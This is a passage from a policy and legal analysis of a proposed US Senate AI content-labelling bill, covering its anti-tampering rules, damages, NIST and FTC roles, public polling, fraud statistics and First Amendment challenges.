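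A researcher acting in good faith may remove, add or alter disclosures to test or improve either the disclosures or detection software. The bill doesn't require a university post, so an independent security researcher should qualify. Publishing the software used in the test is riskier, because the exemption covers the researcher's own tampering but doesn't clearly cover giving other people the means to do it. A program that does little except remove watermarks, and that its author describes that way, could fall under the ban on tools even if the author didn't intend to deceive anyone.

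The tampering rules exempt lawfully authorised investigations, protective work, information security and intelligence activities by federal, state and local officials and their contractors. An undercover officer could therefore use an unlabelled AI-generated profile picture without breaking these rules. The company that supplied the image generator would still have to label the picture.

### The copyright model

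In his office's announcement, Sen. Warner called the bill a "disclosure and anti-circumvention model". The term "anti-circumvention" comes from copyright law. In 1998 Congress passed what are now sections 1201 to 1204 of the copyright code, largely to stop people from breaking the digital locks on films, music and software. The AI bill takes much of its language from those sections, including most of the descriptions of a banned tool, the conditions for libraries and the sums available as damages.

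However, the copyright law bans more than the AI bill does. Section 1201 forbids breaking many digital locks and supplying the tools to do so. Section 1202 protects information such as a photographer's name in a picture's metadata, and this information closely resembles an AI disclosure. People may not intentionally remove it if they know, or have reason to know, that doing so will help someone infringe copyright. The AI bill has no equivalent ban on removing disclosures.

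The copyright law's ban on tools is also stricter, because it covers any tool designed mainly to break digital locks, however its maker advertises it. Under the AI bill, a tool is illegal only if it is also promoted for tampering.

Sections 1203 and 1204 provide stronger remedies than the AI bill. Anyone injured by a violation can sue and recover their actual losses, and wilful violations for commercial gain carry up to five years in prison for a first offence. The AI bill limits who can sue and creates no crime.

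### Who could sue over tampering

The US Attorney General could sue anyone who broke the tampering rules. A state attorney general, or another authorised state official, could sue if the violation had harmed or might harm the state's residents. AI providers and covered platforms could sue if a violation involving their own system or service harmed them. For example, Google might sue the seller of an app that removed the watermark from images made by Google's AI.

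All these cases would go to federal court. States and companies would have to notify the Attorney General and the FTC, normally before suing, and the Attorney General could join their cases. While a case brought by the Attorney General was pending, states and companies could not file new cases against the same defendants over the same violation.

Under the bill, a woman whose face appeared in a deepfake with its AI label removed could not sue, and neither could a viewer who believed it was real. A photographer also could not sue someone who falsely marked their genuine picture as AI-generated and sold it. The bill forbids that conduct, but the photographer would have to persuade a public official or an affected company to bring the case.

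Courts could order violators to stop, but could not impose a prior restraint, an order that unconstitutionally blocks speech in advance. They could also impound equipment during a case and order it destroyed at the end.

### How the damages would work

The bill provides only statutory damages, which the law sets within a range so that nobody has to prove the size of a loss. For each violation, the Attorney General could choose either up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, device, product, component, offer or service, or a single sum of up to $25,000. The per-act method allows a larger award only when there are more than ten acts. A court may triple the award if it finds that the defendant broke the tampering rules again within three years of losing an earlier case.

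| Acts in one violation | Ceiling at $2,500 per act | Single-sum ceiling | Higher ceiling, tripled for a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $10,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| 10 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| 40 | $100,000 | $25,000 | $300,000 |

Suppose a man sells 40 people an app that strips disclosures. If the court treats the whole business as one violation with 40 acts, he owes at most $100,000. If it treats each sale as a separate violation, he could owe up to $1 million under the single-sum method. A court would have good reason to prefer the first reading, because under the second the single sum would always be at least as large as the per-act amount, and the per-act method would have little purpose.

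These sums are smaller than the FTC's penalties. An AI company could owe up to $53,088 for one knowing failure to label, while someone who deliberately falsified a disclosure would owe at most $25,000 for a first violation. Under the bill, an AI company that lost $2 million because of a tool that strips disclosures could not recover its actual loss. It could do so if the loss came from a violation of the copyright law.

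The limit on paying twice also appears to contain a drafting error. The bill bars a second award of "compensatory damages" for the same conduct but never provides for compensatory damages. Read literally, it could let a defendant be charged statutory damages by the federal government and then by a state. The copyright law allows compensation for actual losses, so the drafters may have removed that remedy and forgotten to update the limit.

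A court may reduce or cancel damages for people who had no reason to think they were breaking the law. It must cancel them for libraries, archives, educational institutions and public broadcasters that prove the same thing.

### The working group and the FTC's powers

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, would set up the bill's working group in coordination with the FTC.

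Its members would include federal agencies, AI developers, online platforms, academics, privacy advocates, news organisations and the bodies that write provenance standards. The bill also calls for experts in cryptography and disability access, designers, consumer psychologists and people who represent victims of AI-generated content. Unions and creators' associations make up much of the bill's support but are not on the list. NIST could still add them as other appropriate members.

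The group would have to produce technical standards for labelling content and displaying its provenance. It would consider how to make disclosures hard to remove, make tampering evident and keep a disclosure intact when a file moves between apps or devices. It would also advise the FTC on how accurate a detection tool should be, which tools are good enough and whether the bill's requirements are feasible. The group would also research how labels affect consumers and how to avoid overwhelming them, though Congress would already have made the labels compulsory by then.

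The FTC could then write exceptions to the labelling duties for trivial content or other categories, after public notice and comment. It could also specify standards that serve as a safe harbour, meaning that a company that follows them counts as complying with the law. Companies would value that certainty because many of the definitions are unclear.

The safe harbour may be too broad. A company that follows the FTC's standards would count as complying with "this section", which contains all the labelling duties. If the FTC endorsed a metadata standard without saying more, a company might argue that adding the metadata also excused it from putting a visible label on the picture. The FTC could prevent this by writing standards for each duty or by limiting what it endorses.

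### Duties that start before the standards exist

The bill has no effective date, and a federal law without one normally takes effect when it is enacted. If the president signed an identical bill on 1 July 2027, the latest dates would be:

| Step | Deadline in the bill | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling and tampering rules apply | None stated, so at enactment | 1 July 2027 |
| NIST forms the working group | 90 days after enactment | 29 September 2027 |
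| The group publishes standards | One year after it forms | 29 September 2028 |
| NIST reports to Congress | 180 days after the standards | 28 March 2029 |
| The group ends | 60 days after the report | 27 May 2029 |

NIST or the FTC could reconvene the group later. The group's first standards might not appear until about 15 months after the duties began. During that time, AI companies would have to add machine-readable disclosures that conform to or work with standards that did not yet exist.

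A company could print "AI-generated" on a picture or identify a chatbot without a technical standard, and the FTC could enforce those duties immediately. The agency would have more trouble penalising a company for using the wrong metadata format, because it would have to show that the company knew, or must have known, that the law prohibited that format.

The simplest solution would be to delay the duties that depend on standards until some months after the working group publishes those standards. If Congress didn't do that, the FTC could use its safe-harbour power to temporarily endorse an existing standard, such as C2PA's Content Credentials, because the bill doesn't make the agency wait for the working group. The bill doesn't require the FTC to do this, however.

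### NIST's work on synthetic content and its capacity

The working group could build on NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), which surveyed methods of watermarking, recording metadata, detecting AI-generated material and testing all of these. It found no complete solution and suggested that some techniques, such as hidden watermarks and signed metadata, work better together. The report, now two years old, also warned that nobody had fully examined how well many of the techniques worked, and that most might be years from wide use on mobile devices.

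The history of that report suggests that the bill's one-year deadline is tight. President Biden called for the work in his executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. According to NIST's progress page, *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content*, the agency released a draft on 29 April 2024 and asked for public comments by 2 June. NIST approved the final version that November, a little over a year after the order. The report was a survey, and agreeing on standards that competing companies must follow is harder, although the group could borrow from the survey and from existing industry standards.

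NIST also has fewer people than it did then. It has lost more than 700 jobs since 2025, including 89 at a laboratory that tests and validates the government's encryption, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The American Institute of Physics reported that the agency shrank by 17% in the first full year of Trump's second term. Funding for its laboratory programmes fell by only about 1.6%, from $857.2 million in fiscal 2025 to $843.9 million in fiscal 2026, according to a March budget presentation by NIST (2026). The shortage is therefore mainly of staff, and the agency can't quickly replace people who understand watermarking or cryptography.

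NIST is still taking on AI work. In July 2026 it launched a platform that uses exclusive data to grade AI models in selected areas, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). On 25 June, the day the sponsors announced the labelling bill, a House committee advanced a separate bill to write NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

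But the centre's priorities are mostly about security. In its budget plans for fiscal 2027, NIST (2026) wanted CAISI to test commercial AI systems for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, to study advanced Chinese models, and to assess AI progress. The labelling bill would give NIST a large new job with a fixed deadline but authorises no money for it. Unless Congress funded the work separately, NIST would have to take people from its other work.

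## The case for compulsory labels

The bill's fifteen endorsers have somewhat different reasons to support it. Five are consumer or civic groups, such as Public Citizen and the Consumer Federation of America, whose usual concern is deception. The other ten are unions and creators' associations, such as the Authors Guild and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members also compete with AI for work.

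### The right to know

The sponsors' basic argument is that people deserve to know whether AI made what they are looking at. In a Senate speech for the 2023 bill, which appears in his office's *Schatz Calls For AI-Generated Content To Be Clearly Labeled*, Schatz argued that people have always assumed a picture or recording comes from its stated source and was created by a human, but that AI has made this assumption unsafe. A label would give viewers back that information.

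This argument applies even if nobody can show that a particular picture did any damage. Someone who admires a photograph of a place that doesn't exist has lost no money, but might still reasonably want to know. Public Citizen's J.B. Branch made a broader version of the argument in the announcement from Senator Mark Warner's office, saying that trust and an informed public require transparency. Schatz also thinks labels would help companies that use AI earn trust in their content.

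The sponsors sometimes treat two questions as one. Curtis wants people to know whether a human or an AI created something, while Schatz wants them to know whether it is "real or not". People can learn only the first of these from an AI label. An old war photograph posted as today's news would need no label, but an accurate AI reconstruction of a real event might.

### Whether Americans want labels

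Most Americans support compulsory labels. In the summer of 2025 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,509 adults whether they favoured "requiring clear labels when content has been generated or heavily modified by AI". Verasight's *Clear labels for AI-generated content have broad support* reports that 71% were in favour, including 50% who were strongly in favour, and only 6% were against. The question didn't mention any cost or penalty, so support for a particular law might be lower. PhoneArena's *44% say they can spot AI fakes. Can you?* describes a CNET survey of social media users in which 51% wanted better labels and 21% wanted a total ban on AI images and videos on social media.

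People often cite a higher figure from Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). In the June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or people had made pictures, videos and text. The question wasn't about labels or a law, though Search Engine Journal's *Pew*, a trade-press article on the survey, took the result to mean that 76% want labels. Someone could think it important to spot AI content but prefer better detection software or school lessons to labels.

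Polls seem to differ on whether people trust themselves to spot AI content. In Pew's survey, 53% were not too confident or not at all confident, but Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content* reports that 57% of respondents were at least somewhat confident. Much of the difference comes from people who gave a middling answer. Only 16% of Verasight's respondents were very confident, close to the 12% whom Search Engine Journal counted as confident in Pew's survey.

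People may be more confident about spotting AI-generated pictures than AI-generated writing. Verasight's *Seven-in-ten Americans feel confident spotting AI-generated videos* reports that 71% of 1,000 adults asked about video alone in November 2025 had at least some confidence, although that includes 26% who chose the middle of five answers. The Nation (2026) reported that a majority in the spring 2026 Yale Youth Poll were highly confident about images and videos.

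None of these figures measures how well people can spot AI content. People's confidence in their ability would count against labels only if it were justified. Those who wrongly believe they can spot a fake arguably need a label more than those who know they can't.

### Who should do the checking

Schatz said in his 2023 speech that labelling "puts the onus where it belongs", on companies and not consumers. The company that runs an image generator knows that its pictures are AI-generated and can record this automatically. Without a label, a million viewers would each have to investigate a picture separately, and most would do it badly.

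*Can You Identify AI Content?* (O'Rourke, 2026) reports a CNET survey in which 72% of social media users take some step to check whether images or videos are legitimate. The most common method, used by 60%, is to look for visual flaws such as distorted hands or odd shadows. This will work less often as image generators improve. Only 25% search for the picture elsewhere, and 5% use a detection tool, while 25% do nothing to check. Labels would help the 30% who already look for them and might reach some of those who don't check.

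The bill would shift much of this work to companies, but viewers would still have to judge any picture that arrived without a label. Branch also said that people shouldn't have to "play detective" when they open a text message. The bill would help least with text messages, because it excludes writing and may not cover private messaging.

The sponsors don't explain in their announcement why companies couldn't label AI content voluntarily, but the bill's design suggests an argument. A platform can reliably flag an AI picture only if the generator has marked it, and viewers benefit from the mark only if the platform displays it. A company that acts alone therefore gets little for its effort, and a generator that puts a visible notice on every realistic picture may lose customers to one that doesn't. A legal duty would remove that disadvantage, at least among companies that obey it.

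Music streaming services have no common approach to labeling AI tracks. According to Music Business Worldwide, Deezer detects and tags them itself, Apple Music asks record labels and distributors to declare them, and Spotify has tested tags only for artists who choose to disclose their use of AI. The same song could carry a tag on one service and none on another. A federal rule might make tagging more consistent, although the bill doesn't clearly cover streaming services.

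Warner also points out that other countries are adopting labelling rules, and he wants the United States to catch up and then set the global standard.

### The fake Pentagon explosion

The sponsors' best-known example is the picture of black smoke near the Pentagon that spread on the morning of 22 May 2023. *Fake Image of Pentagon Explosion Briefly Sends Jitters Through Stock Market* (Marcelo, 2023), an Associated Press report, traced part of its route. A Twitter account with a verification mark, which falsely appeared to belong to Bloomberg News, shared the claim. The Russian state outlet RT also shared it with its more than three million followers. The local fire department then announced that there had been no explosion.

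The S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, fell by about 0.3% and quickly recovered. Bloomberg Law's *Fake AI Photo of Pentagon Blast Went Viral, Tripped Stocks* (2023) said this was possibly the first time an AI-generated image had moved the market. Snopes (2023), a fact-checking site, said only that the picture may have caused the dip. The timing makes a connection likely, as does the brief rise in gold and government bonds, which investors tend to buy when frightened.

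AI also probably made the picture. Hany Farid, an image forensics expert at Berkeley, told Marcelo that the grass and concrete faded into each other and that the fence was irregular, both typical flaws of AI images at the time.

False news could move markets before generative AI existed. *FaNDS* (2020), a paper on detecting fake news, reports that the S&P 500 fell by 0.9% in 2013 after a fake tweet said an explosion at the White House had injured President Obama. That was three times the fall in 2023. Schatz accepts that deception is old, but says anyone can now do it on a large scale more quickly and cheaply than before.

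Nobody can say whether the bill would have stopped the Pentagon picture, because the news agency AFP could not identify its original source (The New Arab, 2023). The picture may not have come from a company that would have obeyed a labelling law. If it did, a label might have helped even if the person who first posted it meant to deceive. False news also spreads through people who believe it, and some of them would presumably not have shared the picture if they had seen "AI-generated" on it.

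But much of the claim spread as text. RT wrote of "reports of an explosion", and a trading program that processes headlines and acts on them within milliseconds would not have processed the picture. A label may not prevent trouble even when it stays in place. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a paper on the risks of image generators, describes a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing that carried an AI label. The Chinese authorities detained its publisher anyway.

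The sponsors' other example of false news, the pictures of Donald Trump's arrest, may be a better argument for the bill. People often make such pictures as jokes and have no reason to remove a label, so the label would still be there when somebody shared the picture with people who didn't know it was a joke.

### Fraud and cloned voices

The sponsors also argue that labels would protect people from fraud, particularly from callers who imitate a relative's voice. In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to its latest report, the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). People aged 60 and over filed 14% of those complaints but reported 39% of the losses.

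The AI-related losses were about 4% of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to all internet crime. The true share may be higher, because the FBI thinks many victims don't realise AI was involved. But some of the AI-related frauds might have succeeded without AI.

Voice-cloning scams, the sponsors' example, account for little of the reported losses. Victims lost over $5 million to what the FBI calls "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a loved one in trouble. They lost $632 million, or 71% of the total, to investment fraud. The table shows how the bill would apply to the main kinds of fraud the FBI describes.

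| Fraud | AI-related losses in 2025 | How criminals use AI | What would need a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | Chat messages; fake videos and voices of celebrities and executives | The videos and voices |
| Business email | $30 million | Emails that imitate an executive; cloned voices | The voices |
| Romance and family emergencies | $19 million | Fake profiles and scripts; cloned voices of relatives | The voices and any realistic pictures |
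| Employment | $13 million | Altered voices, and possibly deepfakes, in job interviews | The voices and any deepfake video |

The FTC (2026) reported a much larger figure: $3.5 billion in reported losses to impostors in 2025, nearly three times the amount in 2020. The agency told Congress it had received more than a million reports. But it doesn't count cases involving AI separately, and many of these frauds don't need AI. Some of the most costly begin with a fake security alert, often one that appears to come from a bank.

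A criminal can look for a tool that doesn't add a label, even where the bill requires one. Schatz's point about speed is a partial reply. If the popular services all labelled their output, a con artist who can now make a convincing fake in a few minutes would have to do extra work, and some opportunists might give up or make mistakes.

Organised criminals are less likely to be put off. About $659 million of the AI-related losses involved cryptocurrency, and the FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud largely to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia. Such an enterprise could run a downloadable model on its own computers and remove the labelling code.

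The bill's ban on knowingly distributing unlabelled AI content for money could apply to fraudsters, but they already risk prison, so the threat of civil damages would add little. The ban might have more effect on a middleman with a legitimate business, such as an advertising network that knowingly runs a fake celebrity endorsement.

### Human work and machine work

Performers and authors have another reason to want labels, since buyers can't prefer human work they can't recognise. Tim Friedlander, president of the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), said in the announcement that companies and others were already cloning actors' voices without clear disclosure. He wants a market in which "authenticity is not left to guesswork". A label would let listeners who care who made a recording choose to pay for a human performance, and other listeners could ignore it.

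The bill would serve voice actors fairly well because it covers sound as fully as pictures. Audio coverage matters to the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), which says on its policy page that it successfully lobbied to remove an exemption for audio-only advertisements from a California law on AI in advertising.

A label wouldn't tell listeners whose voice the AI had copied, or whether the actor had agreed and been paid. This is one reason SAG-AFTRA has supported labelling alongside other measures. Its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, spoke about helping victims identify the people who misuse AI when he praised a different bill, by Senator Maria Cantwell. The AI Labeling Act doesn't require a disclosure to identify the user. The NO FAKES Act, a third bill, would address consent more directly by giving people a federal property right in their voice and likeness.

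The Authors Guild would get much less from the bill than its endorsement suggests, because the bill excludes writing. The Guild's chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, said that readers deserve to know whether a human wrote what they are reading. The bill might require a label on a book's realistic AI-generated cover, but it would not require one for the text inside, even if AI wrote all of it.

Rasenberger's argument fits the 2023 bill better than the new one, as does Kennedy's promise, in FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill targets labels and disclosures on AI products* (2023), to tell people whether AI had made what they were "reading, seeing or hearing". The Guild may see the new bill as a first step, or it may have carried over its support from the earlier version.

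The Guild has some public support for a broader law. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* reports a June 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, in which 73.7% said that a political campaign should always disclose when it uses AI to write or generate messages. Only 9.9% would limit disclosure to images, video and audio, as the bill does.

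## The free-speech case against compulsory labels

Most AI-generated pictures and recordings are legal. People use AI to make jokes, illustrations, advertisements and political arguments, and the First Amendment protects nearly all of this work, just as it protects work made with a camera or a pencil. It also protects a right not to speak, so the government usually can't make people add a statement they would rather leave out, even a true one. Opponents of labelling laws argue that requiring an "AI-generated" label on a lawful picture forces people to add such a statement, and that the requirement is unnecessary because fraud and defamation are already illegal.

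### The opponents and their targets

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, objects in *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) that labelling rules in that year's state AI bills would turn developers and users into "government mouthpieces for views they may not hold". That overstates the problem, because "AI-generated" is a fact, not a view. But the Supreme Court has also protected people from having to state facts, so FIRE can object to the labels without claiming that they express views.

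FIRE also argues that the law should punish the person who commits a fraud, whatever tool that person used, and that legislators should write new rules only for real gaps. This approach works well for a scammer who clones a grandson's voice, but less well for the fake Pentagon explosion, which defamed no one and may not have defrauded anyone. Congress couldn't simply ban such lies either. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and the justices suggested answering false speech with true speech. Supporters of the bill could say that a label does that, though the bill would compel that speech.

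In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026), of the technology think tank TechFreedom, defends the premise that AI output is protected speech. Barthold argues that people have a right to receive information from any source, and that AI companies make editorial choices when they select training data and set guardrails. The right to receive information is a weak argument against labels, which give people more information. One of Barthold's examples is a 1965 case in which the government made people return a postcard before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad, but a label puts no such obstacle in a reader's way. The argument about editorial choices is more useful to opponents, since a compulsory label overrides a company's choice about what its system produces.

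In *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use*, Calvert (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, criticises a New York bill that would make news organisations disclose substantial use of generative AI. Calvert quotes Spence Purnell of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who called compulsory disclosure "constitutionally treacherous territory". Calvert also complains that the bill doesn't explain how much AI makes a story "substantially" AI-written. The Senate bill has a similar weakness, because it covers content that AI has "substantially modified" without defining the phrase. Courts can strike down a speech law for vagueness alone, because people who can't tell what it covers tend to avoid lawful speech as well.

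When California was considering a law that would make platforms remove or label election deepfakes, the American Civil Liberties Union warned that platforms would "aggressively censor" lawful posts because they had no sure way to identify deceptive ones. The warning appears in a court filing by a conservative Christian legal group, Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026). The Senate bill gives platforms less reason to censor because they would flag files that already carry a disclosure and wouldn't have to judge whether anything was deceptive.

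All these arguments predate S. 4915, though Calvert's article appeared just the day before Schatz introduced the bill. The arguments are about state proposals or AI regulation in general, so some apply to this bill better than others.

### Strict scrutiny and the lenient test

Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that compel speech. The government must prove that it has a compelling interest, meaning a goal of the highest importance, and that no less restrictive method would achieve it. Most laws fail this test. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court applied strict standards even to compelled statements of fact. It struck down North Carolina's requirement that professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached charities.

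Businesses get less protection when they advertise. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), Ohio had disciplined a lawyer for advertising that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court sided with Ohio on that point, reasoning that an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding facts about a service. A state may therefore require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells, if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

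The Court limited this lenient test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a case about pregnancy centres in California that mostly opposed abortion. Licensed centres had to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply the lenient test to this notice because it described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is controversial. Unlicensed centres had to disclose a plain fact about themselves, that they had no licence. The Court ruled for them too, because California had not shown that the notice would solve a real problem and because the required wording was long enough to drown out a short advertisement.

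Lower courts disagree about whether the public's desire for information is enough to justify forcing a business to disclose it. In 1996 a federal appeals court in New York blocked a Vermont law that required labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone. It held that consumers' curiosity alone could not justify compelling even an accurate statement. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., allowed compulsory labels showing where meat animals were born, raised and slaughtered, although the labels were not meant to prevent deception. The sponsors' argument that people deserve to know whether AI made a picture would be much stronger under the meat decision. Their argument about fraud is safer, because preventing deception is a valid reason for compulsory labels under any version of the test.

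The label "AI-generated" is short and factual, so it meets much of the lenient test. One exception might be a genuine photograph with a single AI edit that changes its meaning. The photographer could fairly complain that "AI-generated" misdescribes the picture, although the bill only requires the notice to say that the output "includes" AI-generated content.

The larger difficulty is that the lenient test is for commercial speech, and most pictures people make with AI aren't advertisements. The government would argue that the label describes a product the AI company is selling. Opponents would answer that the finished picture is the customer's own speech. Whether the visible label survives would probably depend on which argument a court accepts.

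### Rulings on election deepfakes

No court is known to have ruled on a general labelling duty like the one in S. 4915. The closest decisions are about state laws on election deepfakes. The best known arose from a mock campaign advertisement that Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted in July 2024. In it, an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said the video should be illegal, and in September he signed two laws on election deepfakes. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), the case page kept by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, later joined the case.

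One of the laws, AB 2839, banned realistic fakes that were likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, or to undermine confidence in an election. It allowed satire only with a notice that the content had been manipulated for that purpose. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck the law down in *Kohls v. Bonta* in August 2025. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections, and cited the robocalls that imitated President Biden before the 2024 New Hampshire primary. But he found that the state had less restrictive options, including fact-checking, public education about AI, and existing defamation and privacy laws.

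Mendez also rejected the compulsory notice on satire. California wanted him to treat it like the disclosures that campaign donors and advertisers make, which face a milder test. He applied strict scrutiny because the notice intruded on creative work. He wrote that the notice would "kill the joke", and in many videos it would have filled the whole screen.

Lyons (2025), in *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*, called the ruling a landmark, but it came from a trial court and doesn't bind other judges. In January 2026 a second judge, Shanlyn Park, reached a similar result when she struck down a Hawaii law against recklessly distributing deceptive election media without a disclaimer, the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy reported in *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). Park found that the law discriminated by content and speaker (The Washington Times,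 2026). The law also made the conduct a crime, as Calvert (2026) noted in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*.

The Senate bill avoids the worst features of both state laws. It doesn't ban any picture because of what it depicts, and it applies to every subject. California's law punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one, which Mendez considered viewpoint discrimination. The Senate bill treats both the same. His reasoning about the compulsory notice is harder for the bill's supporters to dismiss, because under it any label the government forces onto noncommercial creative work would face strict scrutiny.

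California's other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove some election deepfakes and label others. Mendez blocked it in the same month on different grounds. He relied on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability as publishers of what their users post, and held that adding a label to a post is similar to editing it. California appealed in September 2025. *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) urged the appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, to find that the law also violated the First Amendment. The brief objects, among other things, that such laws apply to true speech, and cites a Republican advertisement from March 2026 in which a deepfake of the Texas Democrat James Talarico used his own words.

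The lawyers' case page showed no decision from the Ninth Circuit as of August 2026, and no later decision is known. The issues listed in the challengers' brief all concern AB 2655, so the ruling against AB 2839 appears to stand. Congress may also learn little about S. 4915 from the appeal. Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws, but Congress can make exceptions to its own statute. The Senate bill doesn't mention Section 230, so a platform could still claim immunity under it, but a court would probably hold that the newer and more specific law prevails.

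### Rulings on company disclosures and AI output

Governments have done better in court when they have required companies to disclose facts about their own business. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a California law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data, but a federal court refused to block it. In July 2026 the state was asking the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

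In November 2026 the same appeals court ruled that California can make companies report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy, but it temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and financial risks from climate change, Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reported. The two sides had argued over whether the laws involved "purely factual, uncontroversial disclosures" in commercial speech, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California's SB 253 and SB 261* (2026). The requirement that survived covers emissions a company can measure, while the others involve more estimation and judgement. If that difference mattered to the court, the ruling supports the bill's machine-readable disclosure, since an AI company knows exactly which system made a file and when.

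Courts haven't decided whether AI output is speech. In 2025 a Florida judge, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss a lawsuit against Character.AI, whose chatbot had talked with a teenager shortly before his suicide. She doubted that "words strung together" by a language model were speech. The parties later settled. Barthold argues that her reasoning is wrong and would let the government dictate what AI systems must say as well as what they can't.

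When Kohls writes a script and has an AI voice read it, the finished video is his speech, whatever a court decides about a chatbot's replies. This limits how much a ruling that AI output is unprotected would help the government defend compulsory labels. Such a ruling would help most with material that people had little part in making, such as automatically generated videos.

### A satirical video of a politician

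The Senate bill has no exemption for satire, so Kohls's video is a useful test. Suppose he made it with a commercial voice generator after the bill became law and posted it on YouTube to earn money from views.

Supporters could reply that the bill's definition of covered content excludes obvious fiction. But the definition depends on how the recording seems to have been made. Viewers might know that Harris never said these things and still assume that a human impressionist had recorded them. The bill would then require a label even though nobody believed Harris had said the words. Mendez also found that ordinary viewers had mistaken videos by these satirists for real ones. The exclusion would therefore cover satire that is plainly AI-made, but not a polished imitation.

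The voice generator would have to build an audible notice into the recording. Kohls had labelled his original video as a parody, which was arguably more useful to viewers, but that label wouldn't satisfy the bill.

Another reply is that the duty falls on the AI company, not the speaker. This is true when the company produces the file, but not if Kohls then removes the notice. Because he earns money from the video, publishing it without the notice could violate the bill's distribution ban, even if he didn't mean to deceive anyone. The label would therefore be compulsory in practice for someone who makes a living from political comedy.

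The FTC could exempt satire, but courts don't uphold an unconstitutional speech law just because an agency might apply it leniently. An actual exemption would be a much better defence than the power to create one, although officials would then have to decide what counts as satire. Newsom's reaction to a video already marked as parody suggests that politicians shouldn't make that decision.

The bill's bar on prior restraint helps even less. The U.S. Senate text applies it only to court orders in tampering cases, not to the labelling duties. It might stop a judge from ordering Kohls not to publish, but the First Amendment already forbids unconstitutional orders of that kind, and the bar wouldn't protect him from damages. Kohls's complaint would be that the government had added words to his video, which a rule against blocking the video doesn't address.

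The best reply is that the label is factual and could be small. California's notice identified the video as a joke and often covered the screen. A two-second statement that a video contains AI-generated audio would do neither, and a court using the lenient test might well accept it.

Under strict scrutiny, however, the government would have to explain why it couldn't use a less restrictive method, and the bill itself contains one, a notice that YouTube could put beside a video without changing the video. The government could answer that small websites and telephone calls have no such notice. That is a good reason to require embedded labels there, but a weaker reason to require them in YouTube videos.

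### The tests applied to the four duties

The visible label is the duty most likely to fail a First Amendment challenge, at least for some content. A court would probably uphold it for an advertisement with an AI-generated celebrity endorsement, because that is commercial speech and the label would prevent deception. The label would be harder to justify for a political cartoon, a documentary or a novelist's recording of an audiobook, which it would permanently alter. The government would also need evidence that labels reduce deception, which depends on whether viewers see them and change their minds. The burden would be easier to judge if the FTC defined "clear and conspicuous" more specifically, since a small mark in the corner of a picture is much easier to defend than a banner across it.

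The hidden data is easier to defend because it doesn't change how the picture looks and consists of facts about the company's product. Opponents could still call it compelled speech, since the company must write a statement and attach it to someone's work. Their better argument is about anonymity, which the Supreme Court protected for political leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Even if the data omits the user's name, anyone who obtained the company's logs might be able to match the exact time recorded in a file to an account. A rule limiting access to those logs would address most of this concern. Even without such a rule, the hidden-data requirement would probably survive a challenge, given how the courts have treated disclosures about a company's own operations.

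The platform's flag is a closer question because the platform would be making a statement about somebody else's post. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court described a platform's decisions about what to show, remove or label as protected editorial activity. Barthold concedes that this part of the opinion wasn't strictly necessary to the result, though a majority joined it. The Court also indicated, citing *Zauderer*, that requiring platforms to explain their moderation decisions is unconstitutional if it unduly burdens their expression. That suggests a milder test for disclosures, but the Ninth Circuit has applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made platforms report how they moderate content.

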